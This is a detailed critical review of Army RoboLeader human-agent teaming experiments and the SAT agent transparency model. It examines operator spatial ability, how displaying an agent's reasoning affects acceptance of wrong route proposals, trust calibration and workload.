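Another problem is the number of traits and outcomes. The convoy experiment had four traits, counting the two spatial tests separately, and four main outcomes (threats found, false reports, awareness and workload). Each trait could be tested for an overall effect on each outcome and for whether it changed the benefit of assistance, which makes 32 possible tests. Chance alone would make one or two significant. The report gives results for ten, of which three are significant, with p-values between 0.028 and 0.042.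 These could all be real, but after so many comparisons none is convincing on its own. The link between spatial ability and search is stronger evidence than any single convoy result because it has been found repeatedly.

The volunteers in the third experiment had no military experience, and Chen and Barnes consider them similar in age and background to potential operators before training. That seems reasonable, but the Army would use the results to predict how people perform after training, and the volunteers had only about an hour of it. Some differences between people might disappear after a month with the system, and others might grow if people with high spatial ability also learn faster. If the Army already selects for related skills, its candidates will differ less from one another than the volunteers did, and the tests will predict their performance less well.

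### Select operators or change the system?

Chen and Barnes support selecting operators by spatial ability. They cite Lathan and Tracey, who found that people with high spatial ability steered a robot through a maze faster and with fewer errors. They also cite research for the US Air Force by Chappelle and colleagues, who interviewed 53 experts about the abilities that drone crews need. The experts considered spatial ability important both for flying a drone and for operating its sensors. But steering a robot differs from supervising a team, and experts' opinions about a job don't show how well a test predicts performance in it.

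A rough calculation gives an idea of what selection could achieve. The effects in the first three experiments correspond to a correlation of about 0.4 between spatial ability and the number of targets found. In a normal distribution, the better half of the applicants averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The target scores in the first experiment had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so the expected gain from hiring only that half is

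0.4 × 0.8 × 15 ≈ 5 percentage points

Hiring only the top half of applicants would gain one more target out of 20, and hiring only the top tenth would gain about two. The true gains may be smaller, because effects detected in small experiments tend to be overestimates.

Changes to the job made at least as much difference. Having four robots instead of eight improved the search for targets by about 14 points, and automatic spacing improved it by 11. The gap between false-alarm-prone and miss-prone agents was 25 points, though the type of error may not account for all of it. These changes help any operator, and the Army can combine them with selection if it has enough applicants.

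A better agent can also make the operator's abilities matter less. The gap in routes between people with high and low attentional control was 13 points with MP60 and disappeared with MP90. The comparison involved very few people, but the explanation is straightforward, since an operator doesn't need to be good at spotting new icons if the agent reports nearly all of them. Selecting people who can cope with MP60 would be an inefficient way to make up for an agent that misses four out of five events.

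Chen and Barnes also recommend research on training people to manage their attention and interpret spatial information, and on displays that use sound or touch as well as vision. None of the four experiments compared different amounts of training or tested such a display. A first step would be to have people with high and low spatial ability practise the same mission for several weeks. If the low-ability group caught up, an entrance test would mostly exclude people who needed more practice.

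## From the findings to requirements for a transparent agent

The first four RoboLeader experiments varied how many robots people supervised, how often the agent was wrong and how much of the work it did. None of them tested whether operators make better decisions when the agent explains its proposals. In April 2014, the same research group published a model of what an agent should show its operator, and they later applied it to RoboLeader. The publications of 2013 and 2014 contain little evidence that the group derived the model from the experiments.

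### When transparency became a requirement

In their 2013 review of Army human-robot research, Barnes and colleagues summarise the first three RoboLeader experiments and then state the minimum requirements for a human-agent team. The operator must have final authority, and agents "must signal their intentions clearly". They don't tie either requirement to a particular result. Every version of RoboLeader left the final decision to the operator, so the experiments didn't test the alternative. The only explanatory display the researchers had tested, the score bars in the truck chase, had not helped.

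The second experiment is relevant to transparency because the map icons that helped people spot false alarms also showed them the reason for each genuine detour. But Barnes and colleagues attribute this result to the screen layout, and the guideline they draw from it concerns which errors to tolerate.

In the introduction to its 2013 volume on autonomous systems, the Army Research Laboratory had already listed "transparency of action between Soldier and robot" among the aims of a separate robotics programme. There was also a policy reason for transparency, since a 2012 Department of Defense directive requires interfaces for autonomous weapons to be understandable to trained operators and to give traceable feedback on the system's status. Barnes and colleagues quote this directive in their 2017 report.

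In *Human-Agent Teaming for Multirobot Control* (2014), Chen and Barnes review the wider research on intelligent systems. They identify trust and situation awareness as two key issues for people who control several robots with an agent's help, and discuss interface designs that might address them. The 2017 report cites their warning that an agent may misinterpret the purpose of a command if its model of the world doesn't match the operator's. RoboLeader's operators gave instructions by clicking on a map, which left little room for that kind of misunderstanding.

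The clearest link between RoboLeader and transparency is a slide from 4 February 2014 in *Human-Robot Interaction (HRI)* (Hill, Chen and colleagues, 2014). It summarises the RoboLeader findings and ends its list of implications with "Need for Transparency". The findings above it are about performance, workload, spatial ability and gaming, and none of them leads to that implication. The researchers had been working on the transparency model since September 2013, so the slide may reflect that project as much as the RoboLeader results.

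The model appeared two months later in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. The Department of Defense paid for this work through a new programme, the Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative. Chen and colleagues illustrate the model with two of the programme's projects: a robot that accompanies an infantry squad, and IMPACT, a planner for a mixed team of unmanned vehicles.

They argue for transparency on the grounds that people sometimes doubt an agent's actions because they don't understand its state or its reasons. As evidence, they cite studies by Linegang and colleagues, Seppelt and Lee, and others. They cite the two 2012 RoboLeader articles and the 2014 review only once, in a list of relevant earlier work, and don't use any RoboLeader result to justify the model.

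The connection looks closer in later publications. *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2016) stresses that operators need to be aware of the agent's intent, reasoning and predicted outcomes, which are the model's three levels. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) includes an agent that manages subordinate robots among the projects it reviews. By then the researchers had used RoboLeader to test displays of an agent's reasoning. Their experience with the earlier experiments may well have influenced the model, but they didn't derive the model from the results.

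### Where the model comes from

Chen and colleagues define agent transparency as the interface's ability to help an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Simple, readable code therefore isn't enough to make an agent transparent to its operator, and a good interface can make even an agent with complicated code fairly transparent.

The model's name, Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT), refers to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and projecting. Endsley's levels describe what a person knows about the surroundings, while the SAT levels describe what an interface should show that person about the agent.

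John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 work on trust in automation supplied another part. They identified three things on which trust depends:

- Purpose is what the designer meant the automation to do. RoboLeader's purpose was to re-route robots, and an operator who expected it to find insurgents would have trusted it with the wrong job.
- Process is how the automation works and whether its method suits the task. RoboLeader's path generator chose streets one intersection at a time.
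- Performance covers how reliable, predictable and capable the automation is. One of the faulty agents in the second experiment missed eight events out of ten.

Lee later proposed that operators should be able to see all three, along with their history, simplified so as not to overwhelm them. Chen and colleagues also drew on Rao and Georgeff's Beliefs, Desires, Intentions framework, which describes a software agent by what it takes to be true, what it wants to achieve and what it plans to do.

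Chen and colleagues also took from Lee and See the goal of *calibrated* trust, which is trust that matches the automation's reliability. Too much trust leads to misuse, such as accepting a bad route, and too little leads to disuse, such as rejecting a good one. They state that they do not expect transparency to increase trust. A good display should make people trust an unreliable agent less.

An operator may also correctly see that a proposed route is bad but replace it with another bad one. Trust is not the problem here, and a display that only exposed the agent's mistakes would not prevent it. The operator also needs information for finding a better route.

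### The three levels

At level 1, the interface shows the agent's goals, its current state and the actions it proposes. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it considered and anything in the surroundings that it could use. Level 3 adds what the agent expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are.

Each level in Endsley's model builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues treat the SAT levels as separate aspects, so an interface may not need all three. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may be able to decide well enough from the proposed action and its expected outcome, without seeing the agent's reasoning.

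### One detour at each level

The detour example from the account of RoboLeader's path generator can illustrate the levels in practice. A robot at A5 is on a six-block route to E3 when a report arrives that the four intersections from C2 to C5 are hostile. Under the published rule, the robot detours south past B1, a drive of ten blocks, although a northern detour past B6 would take eight. Suppose the robot needs 50 seconds per block.

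| | What the original screen showed | What a SAT display could add |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: goals, status, plans | The robot's position and the proposed route | The robot is still heading for E3. Its old route is blocked at C5. The new route is a dashed line until the operator accepts it. |
| Level 2: reasoning, constraints | A red square over the hostile area | The planner excluded C2 to C5. It turned south because B4 is closer to the far side of the area than B6 in a straight line. It did not compare complete routes. |
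| Level 3: outcomes, uncertainty | No forecast in the published descriptions | The robot will arrive in 8 minutes 20 seconds instead of 5 minutes. If the area extends one block further than reported, seven intersections on the route are hostile. |

The red square comes from the second experiment, and the dashed line from FLEX-IT, a prototype control screen for unmanned vehicles that Chen and colleagues describe. The other additions illustrate the model, and nobody tested them in a display.

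Level 1 changes little here because the original screen already showed most of its information. Level 2 mainly adds the reason for going south.

That explanation is accurate, but it omits the fact that the northern detour is two blocks shorter. An experienced operator could tell from it only that a better route might exist. Chen and colleagues include trade-offs between alternatives at this level, and it would be much more useful to show that the detour is ten blocks to the south and eight to the north. But if RoboLeader followed the published rule, it never calculated the northern route. Programmers would have had to add that calculation, and the comparison would not have explained how the agent reached its decision. Once the agent had calculated both routes, it might as well propose the shorter one.

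The arrival time has a similar weakness. From it, the operator can see that the detour adds 3 minutes 20 seconds, but not that another detour would add only 1 minute 40 seconds. The suggested shortcut of showing only the action and its outcome would therefore not help this operator unless the screen showed the outcomes of at least two routes. Elsewhere in the report, Chen and colleagues recommend that interfaces let people compare several solutions in a "what if" mode. For a route planner, such comparisons may matter more than a full set of levels for a single proposal.

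The warning about a larger hostile area is useful because RoboLeader drew its detours tightly around hostile areas, so a small mistake in the reported boundary could put much of the new route in danger. The northern detour has the same problem at five of its intersections. An operator who knew this might reject both detours and keep the robot further away. The original screen showed the boundary as a plain square, with no sign of how old or reliable the report was.

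All of this assumes that RoboLeader proposes something. The most harmful errors in the second experiment were probably the ones where it didn't, and explaining a proposal can't help with an event that the agent has missed. A level 1 display could help if it listed every event the agent had registered. An operator who saw a red square on the map but no matching entry in the list would know at once that nobody had planned a detour. Chen and colleagues include the agent's current state at level 1, but they define proper use and misuse by how people respond to its suggestions, so their categories don't cover missed events.

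### More information costs attention

RoboLeader's operators had several videos to search, and anything else on the screen drew their attention away from that task. A display that explains the agent in detail could therefore use up the time that the agent was supposed to save. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise as the interface shows more, and they call for experiments on this effect.

They also propose ways to limit the operator's workload. The agent can do calculations that the operator would otherwise do, such as estimating arrival times. Designers can also combine several facts in one picture. Kilgore and Voshell, whose work the report describes, suggested drawing larger icons for vehicles that could reach a target sooner, and using opacity to show how well each vehicle is equipped for the task. An operator could then see at a glance why the agent had passed over the closest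 vehicle. This kind of display would have suited RoboLeader's diversions to high-priority areas.

Explanations also take more attention when people have to read them more often. A mission in the first experiment had six route changes. If each explanation took ten seconds to read, the supervisor would spend one minute out of about twenty reading, which seems acceptable if it prevents even one bad detour. In the truck chase, the plan could change at every corner, and ten seconds of reading per change would have been a serious burden.

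Some evidence suggests that extra information can help busy people. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which a decision aid used green, yellow and red to show how reliable its sources were. When the task was demanding, performance dropped less among people who had these colours than among those who used the aid without them. Bass and colleagues studied automated air traffic control and found that a graphic display of uncertainty was also useful, but that adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy.

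IMPACT provided a more direct test of the model. According to the 2017 report by Barnes and colleagues, Mercado and colleagues gave people a choice between two plans in 24 scenarios, eight at each level of transparency. The agent recommended the right plan in 63% of the scenarios. People made better choices when the display included the agent's reasoning, and better ones still when it added the predicted outcomes. Neither workload nor response time increased significantly, although earlier research had found such increases. But choosing between two plans is much simpler than supervising four robots while searching their videos, so the same display might still have increased workload or response time for RoboLeader's operators.

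Uncertainty is particularly hard to show briefly because people misread probabilities. Chen and colleagues give the example of a success rate that rises from 95% to 99%, which looks like a small improvement but changes the odds of success from 19:1 to 99:1. They recommend ranges or graphics over single probabilities, and training for people who have to use them.

They also recommend presenting military outcomes as chances of success, because people tend to take bigger risks when they see the same choice in terms of losses. This advice is harder to accept fully, because if the wording changes the decision, the designer is influencing the operator's judgement as well as informing it. Calibrated trust might require showing both the chance of success and the chance of failure.

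### How much to show, and when

The model lists things for designers to consider but gives no rule for choosing among them. It doesn't specify how many alternatives to display, how detailed the reasons should be, or whether they should appear with the proposal or only when the operator asks. Chen and colleagues partly address this by not requiring all three levels. They also call for experiments that compare different displays, so that researchers can compile guidelines, and for tests in several fields, because the results may depend on the context.

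The boundaries between the levels are also loose. The report places the planning process at level 1 and the reasoning process at level 2, and it lists past performance under both level 2 and level 3. Uncertainty belongs to level 3 because it concerns the agent's predictions, but an agent can be just as uncertain about the present, such as whether a road is still blocked. Two teams could therefore build "level 2" displays with different contents, which would make their results hard to compare.

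In a second study with IMPACT, Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Adding it improved people's choices, especially when they had to reject the agent's preferred plan, but did not significantly increase their trust. In the first study with the squad robot, information about the robot's reasoning increased trust, but information about uncertainty did not. A follow-up also found no advantage from showing uncertainty, though predictions improved both trust and situation awareness. Barnes and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear in which environments and formats uncertainty is worth displaying.

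Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) give a more favourable summary in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, writing that performance "consistently" improved as agents became more transparent and that people found transparent agents more trustworthy. The first claim is too strong as a general rule, since the 2017 report also mentions that superfluous information hurt performance in a RoboLeader convoy experiment. As for the second, higher trust is an improvement by the model's own standard only if people had trusted the agent too little before. In the first IMPACT study, people trusted the agent more when they saw all three levels, but its preferred plan was still wrong in more than a third of the scenarios. The drop in both misuse and disuse is better evidence that the display worked.

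The levels in these studies were also cumulative, so people saw level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, or all three. Nobody saw levels 1 and 3 without the reasoning in level 2. The studies therefore don't test the 2014 report's most specific suggestion about what to leave out, that an operator in a hurry can skip the reasoning.

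## The convoy experiments that varied how much of its reasoning the agent showed

In the first of two experiments by Julia Wright with Chen, Barnes and Peter Hancock, convoy commanders accepted far fewer of RoboLeader's wrong route proposals when it gave a short reason for each proposal. Most of this benefit disappeared when RoboLeader also displayed how old its information was. In the second experiment, the commanders knew more about the roads ahead, and neither giving reasons nor showing the information's age made a clear difference.

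*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the full account of both experiments. Wright's dissertation, *Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming and Its Effect on Complacent Behavior* (2016), describes two experiments on the same question. Two conference papers, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) and *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), match the first experiment. Barnes and colleagues' remark that short reasons reduced misuse of the agent also comes from this work, so it isn't separate evidence.

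### Three versions of the same proposal

Each experiment had 60 participants, recruited through the University of Central Florida, with an average age of 21. They led the same kind of convoy as in the earlier experiment and again watched the cameras for threats. Each person completed three missions of about half an hour each. In each mission, RoboLeader made six proposals to leave the planned route, two of which were wrong. Each person therefore made 18 decisions in total and should have rejected six proposals.

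The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of three displays:

| Display | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | RoboLeader recommends a new route | The same |
| Reason | Adds the hazard behind the proposal, such as a possible roadside bomb | Adds the hazards on both routes, each with a high, medium or low weight |
| Reason and age | Also adds how many hours ago RoboLeader received the information | Also adds an age for each hazard |

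In terms of the SAT model, the displays varied the agent's reasoning (level 2). None of them added a forecast.

An icon on the map marked each possible hazard on the planned route, and text messages from command either confirmed the hazard or reported that it had cleared. If it had cleared, the commander had to reject the detour. The all-clear was easy to miss because messages arrived about every 30 seconds and some were for other units.

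Wright and colleagues point out that people had all the information they needed with any of the displays. In the first experiment, the reason only repeated what the icon already showed. It may still have made the proposal easier to check, because someone who reads that a detour is due to a possible bomb knows which of command's messages to look for.

### With a reason, people caught more of the wrong proposals

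| First experiment, average per person | Notice only | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.15 | 2.65 |
| Right proposals rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Decision time | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | 8.1 s |

People who saw only a notice accepted 54% of the wrong proposals, while people who also saw a reason accepted 19% (p = 0.001). Those who saw a reason still accepted 91% of the right proposals, so the reason helped them tell right proposals from wrong ones and didn't just make them reject more.

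With the age added, people accepted 44% of the wrong proposals, significantly more than with the reason alone (p = 0.016). Wright and colleagues had predicted both the benefit and its loss, which makes the pattern more convincing than if they had noticed it afterwards. But the size of the loss is very uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 2.7 extra wrong acceptances out of six. The experiment also can't show whether the reason with the age was still better than a bare notice.

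The result is weaker across all 18 decisions. Showing the reason raised the number of correct decisions by 1.6 (p = 0.053), and the drop of 1.0 when the age was also shown was not significant.

### Was it complacency?

Wright and colleagues count each wrong acceptance as complacent behaviour. But in the first experiment, they had told people that the detour was at least as safe as the original route. Someone who took this literally could accept all 18 proposals without putting the convoy at greater risk. Some detours would be unnecessary, but that is a minor drawback when one isn't sure that a bomb is gone. When they compare the two experiments, Wright and colleagues acknowledge that people in the first had no strong reason to reject a proposed route.

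Some people probably did follow such a policy. Eight participants accepted all six wrong proposals. Six of them had seen only a notice, and they account for 36 of the 65 wrong acceptances in that group. The published averages and spreads imply that the other two had the display with reason and age. The experiment can't show whether these eight had stopped checking or had decided that accepting was safer, though asking them afterwards would have helped.

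The researchers also looked at decision times, since a person who had stopped checking would presumably decide faster. The results were unclear. In the first experiment, the group that saw the reason alone made its wrong acceptances fastest, at 6.1 seconds compared with 8.0 for notice only (p = 0.032). That speed would suggest the most complacency, but this group also made the fewest wrong acceptances.

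Decision time is also hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues treat a short time as a possible sign of complacency, but also as a sign of better performance. A long time can mean careful thought or difficulty putting the information together. One of their tables also gives average times below four seconds for all responses to wrong proposals, which can't be right because its averages for accepting and for rejecting them are both above six seconds.

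### Why would the age of a report do harm?

One possible explanation is overload. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* analyzes which parts of the screen people looked at. Wright and colleagues conclude that people who received only a notice were probably complacent, while those with the fullest display were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information.

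The distribution of errors only weakly supports the idea that the two groups went wrong for different reasons. Fewer people with the fullest display accepted every wrong proposal, but 12 people in each group accepted some and not all of them. It also seems unlikely that the fullest display overwhelmed people with information, since it added only the age of a report in hours. Commanders had 15 seconds to acknowledge a proposal, after which the simulation paused until they decided, so they could think about the report's age without missing anything on the cameras.

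The workload ratings don't suggest overload either, since people with the fullest display gave the lowest overall ratings. They reported less time pressure than people shown the reason alone (46 versus 62 out of 100) and less frustration (34 versus 49). The abstract of *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) links greater effort to greater complacency, but in the 2017 report the effort ratings for these two displays differ by only one point.

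In the 2017 report, Wright and colleagues put more weight on ambiguity. They had told people what the age of the information meant but not how to use it. Suppose RoboLeader's information about a bomb is one hour old, and command reported a few minutes ago that the road is clear. The commander should follow command's message because it is newer. But someone who has forgotten that message, or isn't sure it referred to the same bomb, might think one hour is recent and accept the detour.

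The age may also have made RoboLeader look better informed, since extra detail can persuade people even if it doesn't help them judge a proposal. In both experiments, people accepted more proposals of every kind when they saw the age. The share accepted rose from 67% to 77% in the first experiment and from 51% to 58% in the second (calculated from the average errors). People in the first experiment also trusted RoboLeader more when they saw the age.

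The researchers could test this with data they probably already have. The reports were one, four or six hours old, but Wright and colleagues do not break down wrong acceptances by age. If people accepted the detours much more often when the reports were one hour old, they were using the age and misjudging what it meant. If the age made no difference, the extra item may have distracted them or made the agent seem more credible. A new experiment could teach half of the participants to compare the report's age with the time of command's latest message, which should remove the harm if ambiguity caused it.

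Barnes and colleagues describe the extra information as superfluous. That may be true of this task, but the age of a report matters a great deal to a real commander. A designer would do better to conclude that a bare number was a poor way to present it. RoboLeader could instead have displayed a warning that command had sent a newer report about the same place.

### The second experiment: people knew more and rejected more

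In the second experiment, the map also showed icons for hazards on the proposed detour. People normally had one piece of information about the original route and two about the alternative.

| Second experiment, average per person | Notice only | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right proposals rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
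| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Decision time | 10.9 s | 12.5 s | 12.5 s |

None of the differences in errors between the displays was significant. When the display included the age of the information, people again accepted more of the wrong proposals, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones, so the number of correct decisions hardly changed.

The differences between the two experiments are much larger. When RoboLeader gave only a notice, people wrongly accepted an average of 3.25 proposals in the first experiment and 1.00 in the second. Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency. But people also rejected 31% of the right proposals, up from 7%. They made slightly fewer correct decisions overall, so they had become more sceptical of RoboLeader without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

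Wright and colleagues give a plausible reason for this. The detour now had two visible hazards and the original route only one, so people had more reasons to reject the detour. The researchers cite Eldar Shafir's work on how people choose and reject options, and warn that the experiments can't be compared on equal terms. This warning is justified, and it also applies to their claim about complacency.

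People who saw the weights rejected as many correct proposals as people who saw only a notice, even though the weights should have been especially useful here. Suppose the original route has a possible bomb, with a high weight, and the detour has a possible sniper (medium) and fog (low). Someone who only counts icons would reject the detour, and the weights could correct that mistake.

The weights may not have been enough to settle the question, because a person still has to decide whether a medium and a low hazard together are worse than a high one. Wright and colleagues do not describe the messages as giving a total risk for each route. Showing both totals would have been more useful than listing the separate hazards, if RoboLeader actually based its proposal on those totals.

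Showing the reason also couldn't have reduced wrong acceptances by much, because people who saw only a notice accepted just one wrong proposal out of six. The benefit found in the first experiment may therefore still be real, but the second suggests that it depends on what else the operator can see.

### Unequal groups may have hidden a benefit

Before the missions, participants filled in the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation. In the second experiment, people with higher scores made fewer correct decisions, and the scores explained about 14% of the variation in correct decisions (p = 0.004). By chance, the group that saw the reason alone had a higher average score than the notice-only group (39.05 compared with 35.00), and 15 of its 20 members were in the higher-scoring half of the sample.

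Wright and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the scale went with 0.276 fewer correct decisions. From the difference in scores alone, one would expect the group with the reason to do worse by

0.276 × (39.05 − 35.00) ≈ 1.1 decisions

It did slightly better, so the reason may have helped people make about one more correct decision out of 18, not much less than the gain of 1.6 in the first experiment.

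This adjustment is very rough. The same questionnaire did not predict correct rejections, trust or awareness in the first experiment, so its effect in the second could be partly due to chance. Wright and colleagues also report that none of their individual measures met the statistical requirements for a formal adjustment. Still, the imbalance is a good reason not to conclude that explanations are useless when people know more about their surroundings.

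### Search, awareness and workload

| | First: notice | First: reason | First: reason and age | Second: notice | Second: reason | Second: reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats found | 44.5 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 45.3 | 47.7 | 40.3 |
| False reports of threats | 20.8 | 16.4 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| SA: perceiving | 1.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| SA: understanding | 11.4 | 13.2 | 11.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 15.2 |
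| SA: projecting | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |
| Pupil diameter (mm) | 3.71 | 3.56 | 3.46 | 3.77 | 3.43 | 3.48 |
| Average fixation (ms) | 265 | 289 | 266 | 279 | 264 | 272 |
| Fixations | 4,895 | 4,810 | 5,077 | 4,864 | 4,950 | 4,995 |

Showing the reason did not distract people from searching for threats in either experiment. In the first, people who saw it made fewer false reports than people who saw only a notice (p = 0.033). In the second, people found about seven fewer threats when the age was added (p = 0.052). This is the strongest sign of overload in either experiment, and the messages were much longer in the second. But the result is borderline and one of dozens of comparisons, and people did not rate their workload as higher.

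Each mission included six situation awareness questions on each of Endsley's three levels. To test perception, command asked, for example, how many dump trucks the convoy had passed. To test understanding, it asked why the convoy was on its current route. Scores can be negative, evidently because participants lost points for wrong answers.

RoboLeader's message contained much of the answer, so it is surprising that the reason did not significantly improve understanding. The icons may already have made the answer clear. If so, the reason helped in the first experiment by drawing attention to a fact at the right moment, without leaving people better informed by the end of the mission.

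In the first experiment, people perceived more of their surroundings when the agent showed the age of its information as well as its reason than when it showed the reason alone (p = 0.019). Wright and colleagues suggest that these people neglected the routes and watched the surroundings instead. If so, they should also have found more threats, but they found the same number.

To test projection, command asked people how safe their current route would be. Scores rose steadily across the three displays in the first experiment (p = 0.041 for the trend). But someone who had just accepted a detour knew only that it was supposed to be at least as safe as the original route, so some answers must have been guesses. The trend did not appear in the second experiment, where people had actual information about the detour.

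Overall workload did not differ significantly in either experiment. In the second, participants' pupils were larger when they saw only a notice than with the two fuller displays combined (p = 0.045), which suggests that seeing the agent's reason made the work slightly easier. The first experiment showed a similar but non-significant trend, with complete eye data from only 12 people per display. Neither the number nor the length of fixations differed significantly. Across the two experiments, the researchers had to replace five people who fell asleep, so the missions were probably not overwhelming for everyone.

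### Trust was lowest where people did best

After the missions, people rated their trust in RoboLeader on a scale from 12 to 84. In the first experiment, the averages were 58.6 with a notice, 54.4 with a reason and 61.6 with the reason and age. Only the difference between 54.4 and 61.6 was significant (p = 0.029). People who saw the reason alone made the best use of RoboLeader but rated it as less usable than the other two groups did.

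Lower trust makes sense if the reasons exposed RoboLeader's mistakes. Someone who reads that a detour is due to a bomb, and remembers that command has just reported the bomb gone, learns that the agent is unreliable. People who miss the error may finish the mission with a good opinion of the agent. Wright and colleagues reasonably see the lower trust as a sign that people were more critical.

In the second experiment, trust averaged between 51 and 52 with each of the three displays. People had seen more reasons to doubt the detours, which may have made them doubt RoboLeader in general.

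### Which operators made better decisions

In the first experiment, people who did better at comparing rotated cubes made more correct route decisions, found more threats and had better situation awareness. Their advantage on routes was clear only when the agent showed only its reason, and Wright and colleagues conclude that people with high scores benefited more from seeing it. However, the interaction between ability and display was not significant, and the analysis compared 13 people with high scores to 7 with low ones. In the second experiment, scores on the cube test did not significantly predict route decisions.

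The spatial orientation test had the opposite pattern. It predicted route decisions only in the second experiment, where the result was borderline (p = 0.051). In that experiment it was also the best predictor of understanding, explaining about 21% of the variation. Orientation may have mattered more there because people had to compare hazards on two routes. But with two spatial tests and so many outcomes, some results would differ between the experiments by chance. People with high attentional control made better route decisions only in the second experiment, and that result was also borderline (p = 0.051).

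The researchers also measured working memory by having people remember letters while judging whether sentences made sense. In the second experiment, people with better working memory accepted fewer wrong proposals (p = 0.029) and understood more of the situation. This would make sense if the hard part was remembering command's messages until RoboLeader made a proposal. A list of the hazards command had cleared would help everyone with that, especially people with poor working memory.

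In the second experiment, people who scored high on the complacency questionnaire caught fewer of the wrong proposals, as one would expect of complacent people. But they also rejected more of the right ones and rated RoboLeader as less trustworthy and usable. Truly complacent people would have accepted nearly everything. High scorers seem instead to have been worse at judging the proposals, whether right or wrong.

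The label "high" is also relative, since nobody in either experiment scored above 49 on a scale that runs from 16 to 80. The results therefore can't show how people with a strong tendency to complacency would respond to explanations.

### Does more information do harm elsewhere?

Wright et al. note that earlier studies by Mercado et al. and Helldin et al. also found benefits from transparency. Those studies reported other improvements that did not appear in the second RoboLeader experiment, where giving the agent's reason did not improve the search for threats, situation awareness or trust. Neither Mercado et al. nor the RoboLeader researchers found an increase in workload.

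*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* appears to describe the IMPACT study by Stowers and colleagues, which had a very similar structure. The first display showed only a map with the vehicles and proposed routes, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added the uncertainties in its plans. The study reports that transparency improved performance and trust calibration.

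Telling people that the agent is uncertain is more useful than telling them how old a report is. If the agent reports that it is unsure whether a road is open, people have a direct reason to check. If they are given the report's age, they have to work out for themselves how much less certain the information has become. This may be why the third display in the RoboLeader experiment did harm, although nobody has compared the two kinds of information in the same task.

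More information also did not significantly increase mental demand in a study with real robots. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021), 18 students worked in pairs, using tablets to move objects with nine robots. The tablets displayed information directly on the robots, at the edges of the screen, in both places or in neither. The students rated the task least effortful when information appeared in both places (p = 0.027 for the overall difference).

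But they trusted the system most, and were least frustrated, with information only at the edges. The fullest display came second on both. This may be a mild version of the same problem, or it may be noise, since the published tests cover all four displays together and do not compare these two directly. The experiment also couldn't show whether a fuller display makes people accept bad advice, because the information was about what the robots and the other person were doing, and nobody had to accept or reject a robot's plan.

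Designers could let a commander who finds the age of reports confusing switch it off, but giving operators that choice may not help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that greater transparency made people use automation more accurately, but that letting them select the level was no better than giving them a fixed one. Designers still have to find out which information helps. For RoboLeader's commanders, that would mean testing the age of a report with clear instructions before deciding to leave it out.
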